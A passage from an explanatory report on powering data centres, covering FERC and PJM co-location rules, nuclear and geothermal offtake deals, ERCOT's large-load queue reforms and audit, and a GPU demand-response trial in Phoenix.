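This matters because supply in PJM's region is tight. *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026) cites estimates from the environmental group NRDC that PJM will add only 2 to 3 GW of supply a year while data centres add 5 to 7 GW of load. Amazon's contract alone covers about as much capacity as PJM gains in a slow year. The price that PJM pays power plants to be available when needed rose from USD 28.92 per megawatt-day in 2024/25 to USD 269.92 in 2025/26, which raised the annual cost of a gigawatt of capacity from about USD 11 million to about USD 99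 million.

Dominguez replied that data centres can't each wait for a new power plant to be built. If they had to, he said, "we might as well hand over the keys to China", ANS reported. He has a commercial interest in this argument because Constellation sells power from existing reactors. He also addressed only speed, while the critics mainly object to who bears the cost.

A better defence is that the contract doesn't cause the shortage, because a data centre that bought ordinary grid power would use just as much electricity. The contract determines who gets the reactor's fixed price and who can claim its carbon-free power. It harms other customers only if it attracts a data centre that would not otherwise have come to that grid, or lets the data centre avoid charges that others then have to pay. It can help them if the reactor would otherwise have closed for lack of income, as Crane did in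 2019. Constellation's recent applications to extend the licences of other reactors suggest that owners expect demand to last, though it might have applied anyway.

To address the shortage, PJM proposed a plan that would let it cut power to large customers that had not arranged matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026 because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. A data centre in the region can therefore still rely on existing power plants without bringing new supply.

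### Data centres beside power plants

A data centre can buy a reactor's output through the grid, or it can connect directly to the plant, on the plant's side of the grid connection. Such a "co-located" data centre may need less transmission capacity and can sometimes open sooner, but it still benefits from the grid. If the reactor stops for refuelling or repairs, the data centre's operator may want to draw its full load from elsewhere on the grid. The grid also keeps the frequency of the alternating current steady, and some of its power plants stand ready to restart the system after a blackout.

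FERC began to examine PJM's rules for these arrangements in February 2025 and ruled against them on 18 December. The rules did not make clear what a power plant had to do before it could serve a data centre next door, and the owners of the transmission lines had handled requests differently. The rules also created a risk that co-located data centres would use grid services for free and leave households and other customers to pay for them, according to FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026). PJM serves more than 67 million people. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said that clearer rules would help remove the bottleneck in large-load investment.

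FERC settled many of the details in its order of 18 June 2026. Someone must buy transmission service on the data centre's behalf, and the service must match how the site uses the grid. The table applies the options to a 1 GW data centre beside a 1 GW reactor.

| Service | What the data centre may draw from the grid | What happens if the reactor stops |
|---|---|---|
| Full network service | Up to 1,000 MW | The grid supplies the whole site |
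| Interim network service | Up to 1,000 MW, subject to interruption until grid upgrades are finished | The site may have to cut its load |
| Firm contract demand | A fixed amount, such as 200 MW, reserved for at least a year | The site draws 200 MW and covers or cuts the other 800 MW |
| Non-firm contract demand | Up to an agreed amount when firm customers leave capacity free | The site may get nothing from the grid |

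PJM wanted to offer the non-firm service only while the neighbouring generator was out of action. FERC refused, so customers will be able to use it on any day when the lines have room, as Wilson and colleagues explain. That makes it useful to a data centre that needs more power than the neighbouring generator produces. Customers can't switch back and forth between firm and non-firm service to exploit changes in capacity prices.

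FERC also limited an older practice called netting, in which a utility subtracted the output of a customer's own generators from its peak demand and paid transmission charges only on the rest. If a site used 1,000 MW and produced 800 MW itself, the utility paid for 200 MW. PJM still had to serve the full 1,000 MW if the generators failed, but it didn't account for that when planning new lines and power plants. FERC found that netting shifted costs onto other customers, according to the law firm Akerman. Under the new rules, utilities can net only up to 50 MW of load at a single location. Existing users have three years from December 2025 to adjust, and some older contracts are exempt.

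Penalties are meant to keep data centres within the limits they have chosen. A site that uses transmission service it has not reserved will pay a penalty. A site that twice ignores an instruction to cut its load will lose its service agreement. If a site's control equipment malfunctions, PJM can suspend the agreement for up to 120 days the first time and will end it the second time.

PJM proposed to start the new services on 1 June 2029, but FERC asked it to justify that date and to consider offering the interim and non-firm services sooner. Commissioner Judy Chang, who supported the order, warned that costs could still shift to other customers.

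On the same day in June, FERC also ordered six other grid operators, including PJM, to defend or change how they connect large loads. They filed their answers in November. PJM proposed to study requests from large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

### How a conditional contract helps build a reactor

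No small modular reactor (SMR) yet supplies a data centre commercially. A developer has to spend heavily on design, licensing and construction before it sells any electricity, and a lender will want to know who will buy the power. A conditional offtake agreement identifies a buyer, but that buyer is committed only if the conditions are met.

The developer typically reserves a plant's future output for the technology company, which promises to buy it at an agreed price or pricing formula. The promise depends on the developer obtaining its licences, raising the money and starting delivery by a certain date. If the developer fails to meet any of these conditions, the company can usually leave the contract without paying for electricity. Some buyers also invest in the developer or help to pay for early work, which is a stronger commitment because they can lose that money.

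Most of the cost of nuclear power comes from building the plant, so a contract that lowers the interest rate can make a large difference. For example, a 300 MW reactor might cost USD 2.4 billion (an illustrative figure) and produce 2.4 TWh a year. Repaying the whole sum over 20 years would add about USD 103 to the cost of each megawatt-hour at 8% interest, or about USD 81 at 5%. Fuel, staff and maintenance costs are extra.

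Like a wind or solar PPA, the contract protects lenders against low power prices but leaves them exposed to delays and overruns. If the reactor in the example were finished but couldn't start for two years, interest at 8% would add about USD 400 million to the debt. The buyer might also be free to leave the contract by then. Lenders therefore look for other protection, such as a government loan, a construction company willing to accept a fixed price, or an investor who will cover overruns. A contract with a creditworthy company such as Google makes these protections easier to find but can't replace them.

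### What the 45 GW consists of

According to the IEA press release, the pipeline of conditional offtake agreements between data centre operators and SMR projects grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW. In the full report, Spencer and colleagues described a looser collection, ranging from corporate partnerships to PPAs. Their examples include several memorandums of understanding, which usually commit neither side to buy or build anything. The data centre company Equinix has also pre-ordered 20 microreactors from the start-up Radiant and a 500 MW reactor from Stellaria in Europe. Many other projects have no stated capacity, so the total excludes them.

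The IEA's dates for the increase are slightly inconsistent. The report's summary gives a total of 45 GW by the end of 2025, while a later chapter dates the additional 20 GW to January 2026. That chapter lists announcements from January 2025 to January 2026, so the 20 GW most likely built up over that period.

A few large announcements make up most of that growth. Deep Fission, a US start-up that wants to lower small reactors into deep boreholes, announced plans to supply 12.5 GW to data centres "and other large loads". If the IEA counted all of it, Deep Fission accounts for more than 60% of the year's increase, though it has no commercial reactor. Supplying 12.5 GW would take 42 reactors even at 300 MW each, the upper end of the usual SMR range.

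Meta accounts for much of the rest. It has agreements for more than 6 GW of nuclear capacity with suppliers including Oklo, TerraPower and Vistra. The Oklo agreement covers up to 1.2 GW of new SMRs, and the TerraPower agreement covers eight Natrium plants of about 345 MW each, or 2.8 GW in all. Together they would provide about 4 GW of new capacity. Most or all of the remaining capacity, a little over 2 GW, comes from existing reactors. Some of the 6 GW may come from Meta's separate 20-year nuclear power deal with Constellation.

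Meta's two SMR suppliers and Deep Fission have together announced about 16.5 GW, more than four-fifths of the 20 GW increase. The other projects on the IEA's list are more numerous but mostly small or vague. The pipeline therefore depends on a few young companies, and the failure of one could reduce it by gigawatts. Meta's agreements deserve more weight than Deep Fission's announcement because Meta is a single, very profitable customer with a known need for power.

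### Why so little will run by 2030

At 90% of capacity, 45 GW of reactors would produce about 355 TWh a year, almost three-quarters of what all data centres used in 2025. But Spencer and colleagues project that nuclear supply to data centres will rise only from about 75 TWh to nearly 120 TWh by 2030, an increase equal to the output of less than 6 GW of reactors. Nuclear power's share would fall from about 15% to just over 10%, because they project that total generation for data centres will double.

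Small modular reactors (SMRs) will add little to the total in 2030, mainly because the IEA expects the first commercial ones to start only around then. A 300 MW reactor that opened in the middle of 2030 would produce about 1.2 TWh that year. Most of the additional nuclear power in 2030 will therefore have to come from existing reactors. Crane, Susquehanna and about 2 GW from Vistra would together produce roughly 37 TWh a year, not far short of the projected increase. The comparison is only rough, because the IEA's projection covers the power that physically supplies data centres, regardless of who has contracted for it.

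The IEA's earlier *Multiple signs point towards a new era for nuclear power*, written when data centre plans came to 25 GW, projected that worldwide SMR capacity for all uses, including factories and ordinary grids, would reach only 40 GW by 2050 under the policies of the time. The data centre pipeline now exceeds that total. Either governments and technology companies will have to do much more than the agency assumed, or many of the announced reactors will never run. To finish 45 GW by 2040, developers would have to complete 150 reactors of 300 MW, or 15 a year throughout the 2030s.

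Licensing has become faster since then, at least in the United States. In September 2026 the NRC issued the country's first construction permit for an SMR, at TVA's Clinch River site, after a 14-month review (NRC, 2026). On 9 November it issued a construction permit for a reactor that X-energy designed for the chemical company Dow, according to *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow’s Xe-100 HTGR* (Patel, 2026). The reactor is cooled by gas instead of water, and the permit was the NRC's first for that type in almost 60 years and the third for an advanced reactor in 2026 (NRC, 2026).

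The two projects belong to TVA, a utility, and Dow, which wants its reactors for a chemical plant. Technology companies could still benefit, because later buyers of the same designs would have a licensing record and a working plant to inspect. But each owner needs a further licence, beyond the construction permit, to operate its reactors. If construction takes four years, a project that received its permit in autumn 2026 will finish in late 2030 at the earliest.

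Some reactor designs need fuel that is hard to get. Most reactors today run on uranium in which up to 5% of the atoms are the isotope that splits easily. Natrium and X-energy's reactor need between 5% and 20%, a fuel known as high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which few plants make on a commercial scale. Enrichment companies hesitate to expand until they have firm orders, while reactor developers struggle to get financing without a secure supply of fuel. Long contracts can help both. In September the reactor start-up Antares signed a multi-year contract with the enrichment company Centrus, World Nuclear News reported. Designs that use ordinary fuel, such as the one planned for Clinch River, avoid the problem.

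Nobody yet knows what these reactors will cost once developers build them in numbers. A small reactor gives up some of the economies of scale of a large one, and its developer hopes to make up for that by producing many identical units in a factory. If each doubling of the number built cut the cost by 10%, the eighth unit would cost 27% less than the first. Meta's order for eight Natrium plants could provide such a series if Meta and TerraPower carry it through. Other buyers have a reason to wait for the cheaper later units, and a conditional agreement often allows them to, but if they all wait, nobody will pay for the expensive first ones.

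Construction partners and grid connections can also cause delays. The engineering company Bechtel withdrew from a TerraPower project in September, according to World Nuclear News. The same month, FERC refused to put a 750 MW Oklo project in Virginia, which combines several technologies, back into PJM's current round of connection studies. Oklo had told FERC that missing the round would delay the project by at least 18 months (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project to PJM’s interconnection study*). The project has no known link to Meta, but it shows that a reactor developer can face the same wait for the grid that drives data centres to look for alternatives.

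### Geothermal power

A conventional geothermal plant needs hot rock, water and natural cracks that let the water move. Wells bring the hot water or steam to the surface, where it drives a turbine directly or heats a second fluid that boils at a lower temperature. The operator then pumps the cooled water back underground. In most places the temperature rises by roughly 25 to 30°C per kilometre of depth, so reaching 180°C takes a well about 5.5 kilometres deep or more. In parts of Nevada and other volcanic or geologically active regions, rock this hot lies much closer to the surface.

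Google's contract with Ormat Technologies covers up to 150 MW of new geothermal capacity. Ormat is an established builder of conventional plants, so the technology carries little risk. The main uncertainty is whether each site has enough hot water, because a developer finds out how much a well yields only after paying to drill it. If a plant cools water from 180°C to 70°C and turns 12% of the heat into electricity, it needs about 2,700 kilograms of water per second to produce 150 MW. If a good well delivers 80 kilograms per second, that takes 34 wells, plus others to return the water underground.

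Next-generation geothermal methods are meant to work in places without natural cracks or water. In an enhanced system, the developer drills into hot, dry rock, opens cracks by pumping in water at high pressure, and circulates water through them. Fervo Energy, which supplies Google in Nevada, uses this method with horizontal wells like those used for shale gas. In a closed-loop system, the fluid stays inside sealed pipes and picks up heat through their walls. This avoids fracturing the rock, but each metre of pipe collects less heat.

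Meta has contracted for up to 150 MW of next-generation power from Sage Geosystems, a Texas company that also fractures hot rock. Sage can look for sites across a much wider area than Ormat, but Meta accepts more technical risk in exchange. Water may escape through the cracks or cool the surrounding rock too quickly, which reduces output and forces the developer to drill again. High-pressure injection can also trigger small earthquakes, so operators have to monitor the ground and may have to stop pumping.

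The Google and Meta projects would together produce about 2.4 TWh a year if they ran at 90% of capacity, less than 0.25% of the electricity that the IEA expects power plants to generate for data centres in 2030. Geothermal developers can add capacity a few wells at a time and do not need nuclear licences or fuel, so they could expand faster than SMR developers if the wells perform well. Sage and Fervo have to show that their wells stay hot for decades, which a test lasting a year or two cannot establish.

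## Sorting the queue for grid connections in Texas

Most data centre developers would rather connect to the grid than run their own power plant, according to Spencer and colleagues. However, connection queues are full of projects that will never open, and grid operators can't easily tell which ones. The IEA uses Texas as its example because the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), publishes clear figures. Texas has since gone further than most places in trying to sort its queue. It passed a law against speculative requests and began to study large projects together. It then stopped connecting large data centres while ERCOT checked developers' claims.

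### From application to approval

A developer first applies to the utility that owns the local power lines, stating the site, the maximum load and the date it wants power. Engineers then simulate the grid with the new load to check whether lines and transformers can carry the power, whether protective equipment would still work in a fault, and whether the voltage would stay stable.

The grid has to keep working if any one major line fails, so it has less spare capacity than it seems to. Suppose two lines that can each carry 1,000 MW supply an area with a peak demand of 700 MW. Together they could carry another 1,300 MW, but if one failed, the other would have room for only 300 MW more. Connecting a 500 MW data centre would therefore require a grid upgrade, even though both lines would normally run far below their limits.

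If the study shows that the grid needs new lines or substations, the developer signs an agreement and puts up money, and the utility builds them. Before the site can start drawing power, it must pass a stability assessment, which ERCOT runs every quarter, and then get ERCOT's approval to energise. The assessment with a deadline of 1 August 2026 covers sites that want power in the first three months of 2027, so a developer has to be ready for it five to eight months ahead.

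Developers also have to submit computer models of how their equipment reacts to sudden changes in voltage. If many servers switch to batteries at once, the grid suddenly loses a large load, which can be as disruptive as losing a power plant. By August 2026 ERCOT (2026) had reviewed 290 of these models and found only about 18% acceptable at first review, so some of the delay comes from the applicants.

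ERCOT created an interim process for large loads to handle a growing number of urgent requests centrally, according to its *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025). The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a permanent version in May 2025. The system was built for 40 to 50 projects but received 225 new requests in 2025, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*.

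### Why developers ask for more than they need

When applications are cheap, a developer has good reason to apply in several places. If each site has a 40% chance of getting power on time, and the chances are independent, applying at five sites gives a 92% chance of at least one connection (1 − 0.6⁵). The grid operator then receives five requests for a single planned data centre. A speculator may only want to sell a site with a place in the queue. These extra requests lengthen the wait, which encourages others to apply earlier and in more places.

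Nobody knows how many requests in Texas are duplicates. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reported that large customers did not have to disclose as much as power plant developers did, so experts suspect that technology companies file many requests and wait to see which succeeds.

The table compares the queue with the state's record peak demand of about 85 GW, set in August 2023. The first three figures come from Spencer and colleagues, and the later ones from Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*, Walton's *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (2026), and Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026).

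| Date | Large-load requests | Multiple of record peak |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 63 GW | 0.7 |
| April 2025 | 130 GW | 1.5 |
| January 2026 | Over 230 GW | 2.7 |
| April 2026 | 446 GW | 5.2 |
| June 2026 | 438 GW | 5.1 |
| August 2026 | 474 GW | 5.5 |

Data centres accounted for about three-quarters of the requests in December 2024 and around 90% in August 2026. Cancellations slightly reduced the total in February and early March 2026, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), but new requests soon more than replaced them.

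Very little of this load is close to using electricity. Data Center Frontier gave the following breakdown for April 2026.

| Stage | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 GW | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 GW | 21% |
| Had met ERCOT's planning requirements | 22 GW | 5% |
| Approved to energise but not yet operating | 3.2 GW | 0.7% |
| Energised | 5.9 GW | 1.3% |

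According to ERCOT's February status update, the energised figure is the sum of the highest load each site has ever drawn, even if the sites peaked at different times. Their combined load at any one moment is therefore probably lower.

The inflated queue makes the grid hard to plan. In April, ERCOT's preliminary forecast put peak demand in 2032 at 368 GW, more than four times the record, with over 250 GW coming from large loads, according to ABC13. Planners who believed the forecast would build lines for customers who never arrive, but discounting it too heavily would make real customers wait even longer.

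### The remedies on the IEA's list

Spencer and colleagues list several ways to thin out a queue, starting with larger upfront payments. A flat fee of USD 100,000 would hardly deter the developer of a 500 MW site, since opening the site one day earlier would bring in about USD 14 to 16 million, by Cleanview's estimate of data centre revenue.

A deposit that rises with the size of the request has more effect than a flat fee. At USD 50,000 per megawatt, for example, a developer that requests 500 MW at each of five sites but plans to build at only one would tie up USD 125 million. If deposits are refunded on withdrawal, the developer loses only the interest, or USD 10 million a year at 8%. If it forfeits the deposits on the four sites it abandons, it loses USD 100 million. The refund rules therefore matter as much as the size of the deposit. Hyperscalers can afford to lose more than small developers,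 so a large deposit may also drive out some serious projects while rich companies keep their duplicate requests.

Readiness tests require progress that is harder to buy, such as control of the land, permits, equipment orders and a customer. These tests can create a circular problem, because a lender or tenant may want a connection date before committing, while the grid operator wants the commitment before giving a date.

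Under a "first ready, first connected" rule, the operator connects projects in order of readiness rather than application date, so a dormant project can no longer hold up those behind it. Deadlines have a similar purpose, and the IEA notes that some jurisdictions also use incentives or penalties to discourage grid operators from working slowly.

Operators can also give priority to projects that avoid congested parts of the grid. In the example of the two lines, a 500 MW data centre might connect without an upgrade if it were built in an area with more spare capacity. Developers need to know where that capacity is before they buy land, so the IEA also recommends better data on it. Some operators offer non-firm connections as another way to use the existing grid.

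### Senate Bill 6

Texas adopted several of these remedies in Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in 2025. The law covers customers that request at least 75 MW at a single site. They must pay at least USD 100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site and meet standards for financial security.

Applicants must also disclose whether they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to change or drop this one. They can still apply in several places, but planners can see that the requests may be for the same data centre. The rule does not cover requests in other states, so a company choosing between Texas and Ohio would still appear in both queues.

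The law also makes large loads share in the cuts when electricity runs short. In an emergency, once ERCOT has used the reserves available on the market, it can require large sites to switch to backup generators or reduce their load. Sites connected after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility curtail them when it has to cut off customers to protect the grid. These rules protect other customers but don't shorten the queue.

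Latitude Media reported that the law left many details to the commission, which had until December 2026 to finish its rules on disclosure. ERCOT added the commission's draft standards to its own entry requirements without waiting for the final version. The utility AEP objected that this created regulatory risk and asked ERCOT to remove the financial terms or align them with the commission's rule. ERCOT (2026) replied in April that it intended to keep the standards while it waited for guidance from the commissioners.

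Developers also objected to the requirement for contracts. TEBA, a group of large electricity buyers, proposed dropping it and giving projects reasonable time to show that they are ready, according to ERCOT's *PGRR Comments* (2026). ERCOT still requires many projects to have binding agreements with their contractors. This favours developers who have already spent money, as a readiness test is meant to, but it is hard on newcomers.

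### Studying projects in a batch

Studying projects one at a time works badly when many of them drop out. Suppose the area with 300 MW to spare receives two requests for 300 MW each. The first applicant gets the spare capacity, and engineers tell the second to wait for a new line. If the first then withdraws, the second no longer needs the line, and engineers have to redo its study and perhaps the studies of every project behind it.

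In a batch study, engineers examine all the projects together, allocate the available capacity and plan shared upgrades for the rest. Grid operators have long used this method for power plants (Interconnection.fyi, *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More*, 2026). ERCOT (2026) says it is the first independent grid operator in the United States to use it for large customers.

The commission approved the first batch, called Batch Zero, on 18 June 2026. ERCOT sorts applicants into "base load", "studied load" and projects that do not qualify. Base load projects are far enough along for ERCOT to treat them as part of the future grid. Studied loads have to share whatever capacity the study finds. Ionic Digital, for example, has provisional base load status for a 466 MW expansion, which keeps it out of the competition for capacity, according to The Energy Mag's *Ionic Gets Provisional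 ERCOT Status for 466-MW Texas Expansion*.

The entry requirements exclude a large part of the queue from the first study. Developers submitted projects totalling about 205 GW, a lawyer at Bracewell (2026) told the Houston Business Journal. That is less than half of the 474 GW of connections requested. CenterPoint, the utility serving the Houston area, expected about 14 GW of its projects to be eligible (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas' 'Batch Zero' large-load interconnection*).

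These figures show that the requirements can separate early projects from more advanced ones. The missing 269 GW could still return, because developers can try again when the next batch opens, which ERCOT planned for summer 2027. Even 205 GW is 2.4 times the state's record peak, and it includes unqualified projects that ERCOT had yet to reject.

ERCOT received 41 requests from developers for exceptions to its rules. Of these, 21 came from projects without the required study, and ERCOT does not plan to support them. It was willing to consider 11 others, nine of which concerned the deadline for financial security. Developers could also dispute their provisional classification, according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026).

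### The governor's audit

Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* that on 3 August 2026 Abbott ordered the commission and ERCOT to audit all data centres seeking to connect to the grid. ERCOT paused the Batch Zero study and stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency sites of 75 MW or more approval to start drawing power from the grid. Pillsbury, a law firm, told clients that the state must deny connections to projects that fail to meet its requirements.

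Utility Dive called the order a moratorium on new connections, but *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, says it is not a moratorium on development. Developers can keep building, and smaller sites can still connect, but a finished large data centre cannot start drawing grid power without ERCOT's approval.

The audit checks claims that ERCOT had largely accepted without verification. The table lists some of the evidence ERCOT may request from projects that have not yet energised. The requirements vary with a project's route into the batch.

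| Requirement | Proof at application | Further evidence in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the site | Deed, lease, purchase agreement or option | Site design |
| Orders for equipment with long delivery times | Developer's declaration | Purchase orders and delivery schedules |
| A customer for the data centre | Developer's declaration | Proof of electricity service or a binding customer contract |
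| A building contractor | Developer's declaration | The contract |
| Financial security | Utility's confirmation | Letter of credit or bank statement |

ERCOT also planned to inspect some sites due to receive power soon. Developers can explain inconsistencies, but those who fail the checks or do not reply lose their place in the batch. Producing a purchase order is much harder for a speculative developer than signing a declaration.

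A separate review covers the effects on communities of projects of 25 MW or more. ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centres (Weber, 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that regulators told a Texas House committee they had no explicit authority over these effects and would rely on voluntary statements from developers. This part of the audit is therefore more likely to inform new laws than to remove projects from the queue.

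The pause has affected 17 large loads, mostly data centres, that had done everything the old process required and needed only ERCOT's approval to energise. Their combined peak is planned to reach 6.6 GW over about five years, more than the 5.9 GW that ERCOT had recorded for all energised large loads in April.

The audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centre load and cost projects up to USD 15 billion, according to a BloombergNEF estimate reported in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026). The upper figure averages about USD 300 per kilowatt, less than 1% of the price of a cutting-edge AI site, but a company with finished buildings and idle chips could lose far more. Pillsbury advised developers to treat the audit as a condition for financing and customer contracts, so they could find it harder to raise money while they wait, even for projects that later pass.

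Some in the industry supported the state's approach. *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026) reports that operators including Skybox Datacenters and Mara committed to the governor's standards, and that power companies endorsed the batch process. Serious developers stand to gain if the audit removes weaker competitors for the same grid capacity.

So far there is better evidence that Texas can filter its queue than that it can connect customers faster. ERCOT was to deliver the Batch Zero results by 9 April 2027 but said in August that it would miss that date. The delay also holds up ERCOT's long-term demand forecast. Utility Dive reported that an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies had warned that the 2027 legislative session could delay the process further.

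No large data centre was due to move forward before mid-December 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. ERCOT planned to file its two audit reports on 10 December, a week before the commission's meeting. On 7 December, Focal News' *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact* (2026) still listed the release for that week. The number of projects that fail will be the first good measure of how much of the batch was speculative.

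The IEA's *Electricity 2026* estimated that 1,200 to 1,600 GW of the more than 2,500 GW waiting for grid connections worldwide could connect sooner, according to a summary in Particle News' *IEA says the age of electricity has arrived*. That estimate combines the effects of regulatory reform, flexible connections and better use of existing lines, so it does not show what queue reform could achieve alone.

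### Alberta's cap and the federal effort

The Canadian province of Alberta chose a blunter solution. After its government set out to attract data centres, developers asked for 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand. Spencer and colleagues report that the grid operator then imposed a temporary cap of 1.2 GW, or 7.5% of the amount requested, to protect reliability.

With a cap, planners know immediately the most capacity that can connect, however many requests arrive. But the operator still needs a way to decide which projects should get that capacity, and a cap set too low turns away customers the grid could have served. Texas set no fixed total and is using studies to try to work out how much it can connect, which could allow more growth but has taken longer. Singapore began with an even stricter limit, a pause on new projects in 2019, and has since invited applications for 200 MW.

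In the rest of the United States, the federal government has tried to make connection procedures more uniform. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked FERC to consider common rules for loads above 20 MW that connect directly to the transmission grid. In November, PJM and five other grid operators responded to FERC's June order. FERC has not yet decided whether their responses are adequate.

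Regional operators can tailor their procedures to local conditions, but a developer applying in several regions may still face different tests and deadlines. FERC's rejection of most of PJM's plan showed that federal rules also have to leave room for the states, which regulate sales to final customers. The Texas grid, run by ERCOT, has few links to other states and lies largely outside FERC's jurisdiction, so a federal connection standard would not govern the 474 GW in ERCOT's queue.

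## Data centres that cut their demand on request

Grid operators in Texas and Alberta are deciding which data centres may use the available capacity. They could often connect more data centres if each one used less power in the few hours when the grid is short of capacity. A developer can accept such cuts as a condition of a non-firm connection, usually to get power sooner, or agree to them in a demand response contract in return for payment or another benefit.

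### Room outside the peak hours

Utilities build power plants and lines for the hours of highest demand, such as a hot afternoon when air conditioners run everywhere. At other times, much of this equipment has spare capacity. The load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand, measures how fully a system uses its capacity. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, found load factors of 43% to 61% in 22 US grid areas, with an average of 53%.

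Customers pay for power plants and networks whether they run or not. The capital costs of this equipment usually make up 40% to 60% of total system costs, according to Spencer and colleagues, so a new customer who uses spare capacity spreads those costs over more electricity. Data centres should help with this because they use power steadily, with an average load of 75% to 90% of their own peak. But they also draw full power during the system's peak, so planners have to build for that demand unless the sites can cut back.

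In the earlier example, an area has two 1,000 MW lines and a peak demand of 700 MW, and a 500 MW data centre would need a grid upgrade. With a non-firm connection, the data centre could start without one. If a line failed at the peak, it would have to cut 200 MW to keep the other line within its limit, but a failure when other customers were using 500 MW or less would not require any cut. If they used more than that for 2,000 hours a year, and a line was out of service 1% of the time, the data centre would have to cut its demand for about 20 hours a year. The developer may prefer that to waiting years for a third line.

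### Non-firm connections in the United States and Ireland

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in 17 US states from northern Texas to Montana, has one of the clearest schemes. Utility Dive reported that in June 2026 FERC approved a service that lets large customers use, for up to seven years, whatever transmission capacity is available. SPP can cut their supply when lines are congested or in an emergency. Meanwhile, utilities build the upgrades or power plants that the customers need for firm service. SPP also offers a 90-day connection study for large loads that come with new or planned generation.

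SPP's large customers must provide hourly load forecasts in real time and let the transmission operator disconnect them remotely, according to Climate Solutions Law. They must not change their load by more than 20 MW a minute. At that rate, the 200 MW cut in the example would take ten minutes. A line can often carry a modest overload for that long, but a bigger shortfall might force the operator to disconnect the whole site.

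Other regions may follow. In June, FERC told six grid operators to address five subjects, including new transmission services for flexible large loads. It found that existing services may not fit customers willing to limit their use, according to Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration*. In October, California told its three big utilities to consider flexible demand "more explicitly", and one regulator said this could reduce connection delays, according to Utility Dive's *California utilities to develop DER framework* (2026).

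Ireland's regulator instead requires new data centres to have onsite generation, under a connection policy adopted in 2025. Spencer and colleagues report that new large loads there increasingly have to locate alongside power plants. Such a site can relieve the grid without slowing its servers, but its developer also has to wait for generating equipment.

### Computation, batteries and generators

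A data centre can use less grid power by doing less computing. Operators can pause a training run, slow it down or move work to another site. This needs no new equipment, but it leaves expensive chips partly idle and only suits work that can wait or move. Operators can also reduce cooling temporarily.

Batteries let the computers run at full speed while the site takes less from the grid. How much they can help depends on how long they can supply power and how much of that power is already committed to smoothing the load. A battery with four hours of storage would cover a typical cut of about two hours, but a winter cold spell could outlast it.

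Onsite generators can run for as long as they have fuel. Most data centres already have diesel generators for outages, though pollution rules restrict their use. The Nicholas Institute at Duke reports a concern that these generators would run more often if grid operators disconnected data centres at peak times. Virginia has passed a law encouraging utilities to include large customers in programmes that cut demand, but some of these customers face obstacles to using their generators for this purpose (Freedman, 2026, *Some large Virginia customers face hurdles to using generators for demand response*). Gas plants are usually cleaner than diesel, and one that runs only at peak times needs far less spare capacity than an off-grid plant.

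The three methods look the same to a grid operator, which sees only the power the site draws. They differ in cost, local pollution and how long they can last, so a developer may well combine them.

### The Phoenix trial

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that relied on software alone. The start-up Emerald AI ran the trial with Oracle, Nvidia, the utility Salt River Project and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). It used 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs, in 32 servers of eight, at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. At about 400 watts each, the GPUs would draw roughly 100 kW at full load.

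The servers ran four mixes of training, fine-tuning (adapting a trained model with extra data) and inference (using a model to produce answers). Each job had a label showing how far its average speed could fall over three to six hours: not at all, or by up to 10%, 25% or 50%. In the least flexible mix, jobs that allowed no slowdown occupied 14 of the 32 servers. If all servers drew equal power, cutting the total by 25% would mean cutting the power of the other 18 by about 44%.

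Emerald's software could lower the power limit of each GPU, pause a job after saving its progress, or give a job fewer GPUs. Lowering the power limit works almost immediately and slows many jobs only a little, but the slowdown grows as the limit falls. The software used a simulator to predict how each combination of these measures would affect power and speed, and its power predictions were typically within about 5% of the measured values.

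The main tests took place on 1 and 3 May 2025, during the peak hours of two local utilities. Each time, the cluster reduced its power by 25% over 15 minutes, held it there for three hours and returned gradually without rising above its earlier level, as required. In a re-enactment of a Californian emergency of August 2020, the software cut power by 15% and then by another 10%. In 33 experiments with 212 jobs, no job slowed by more than its label allowed.

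However, the labels allowed a job in the most flexible class to run at half speed for six hours and finish three hours late. A three-hour delay would add less than 2% to a week-long training run, but a person waiting for an answer would not accept it, and the team did not slow real-time services. The team had also measured how each job behaved before the test, and it recorded the power used by the GPUs, not by the whole building. Most of the paper's authors work for Emerald AI, whose Varun Sivaram was also an outside reviewer of the IEA's April report. The utilities set the targets, though, so Emerald could not choose an easy test.

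### Trials in London, Virginia and Illinois

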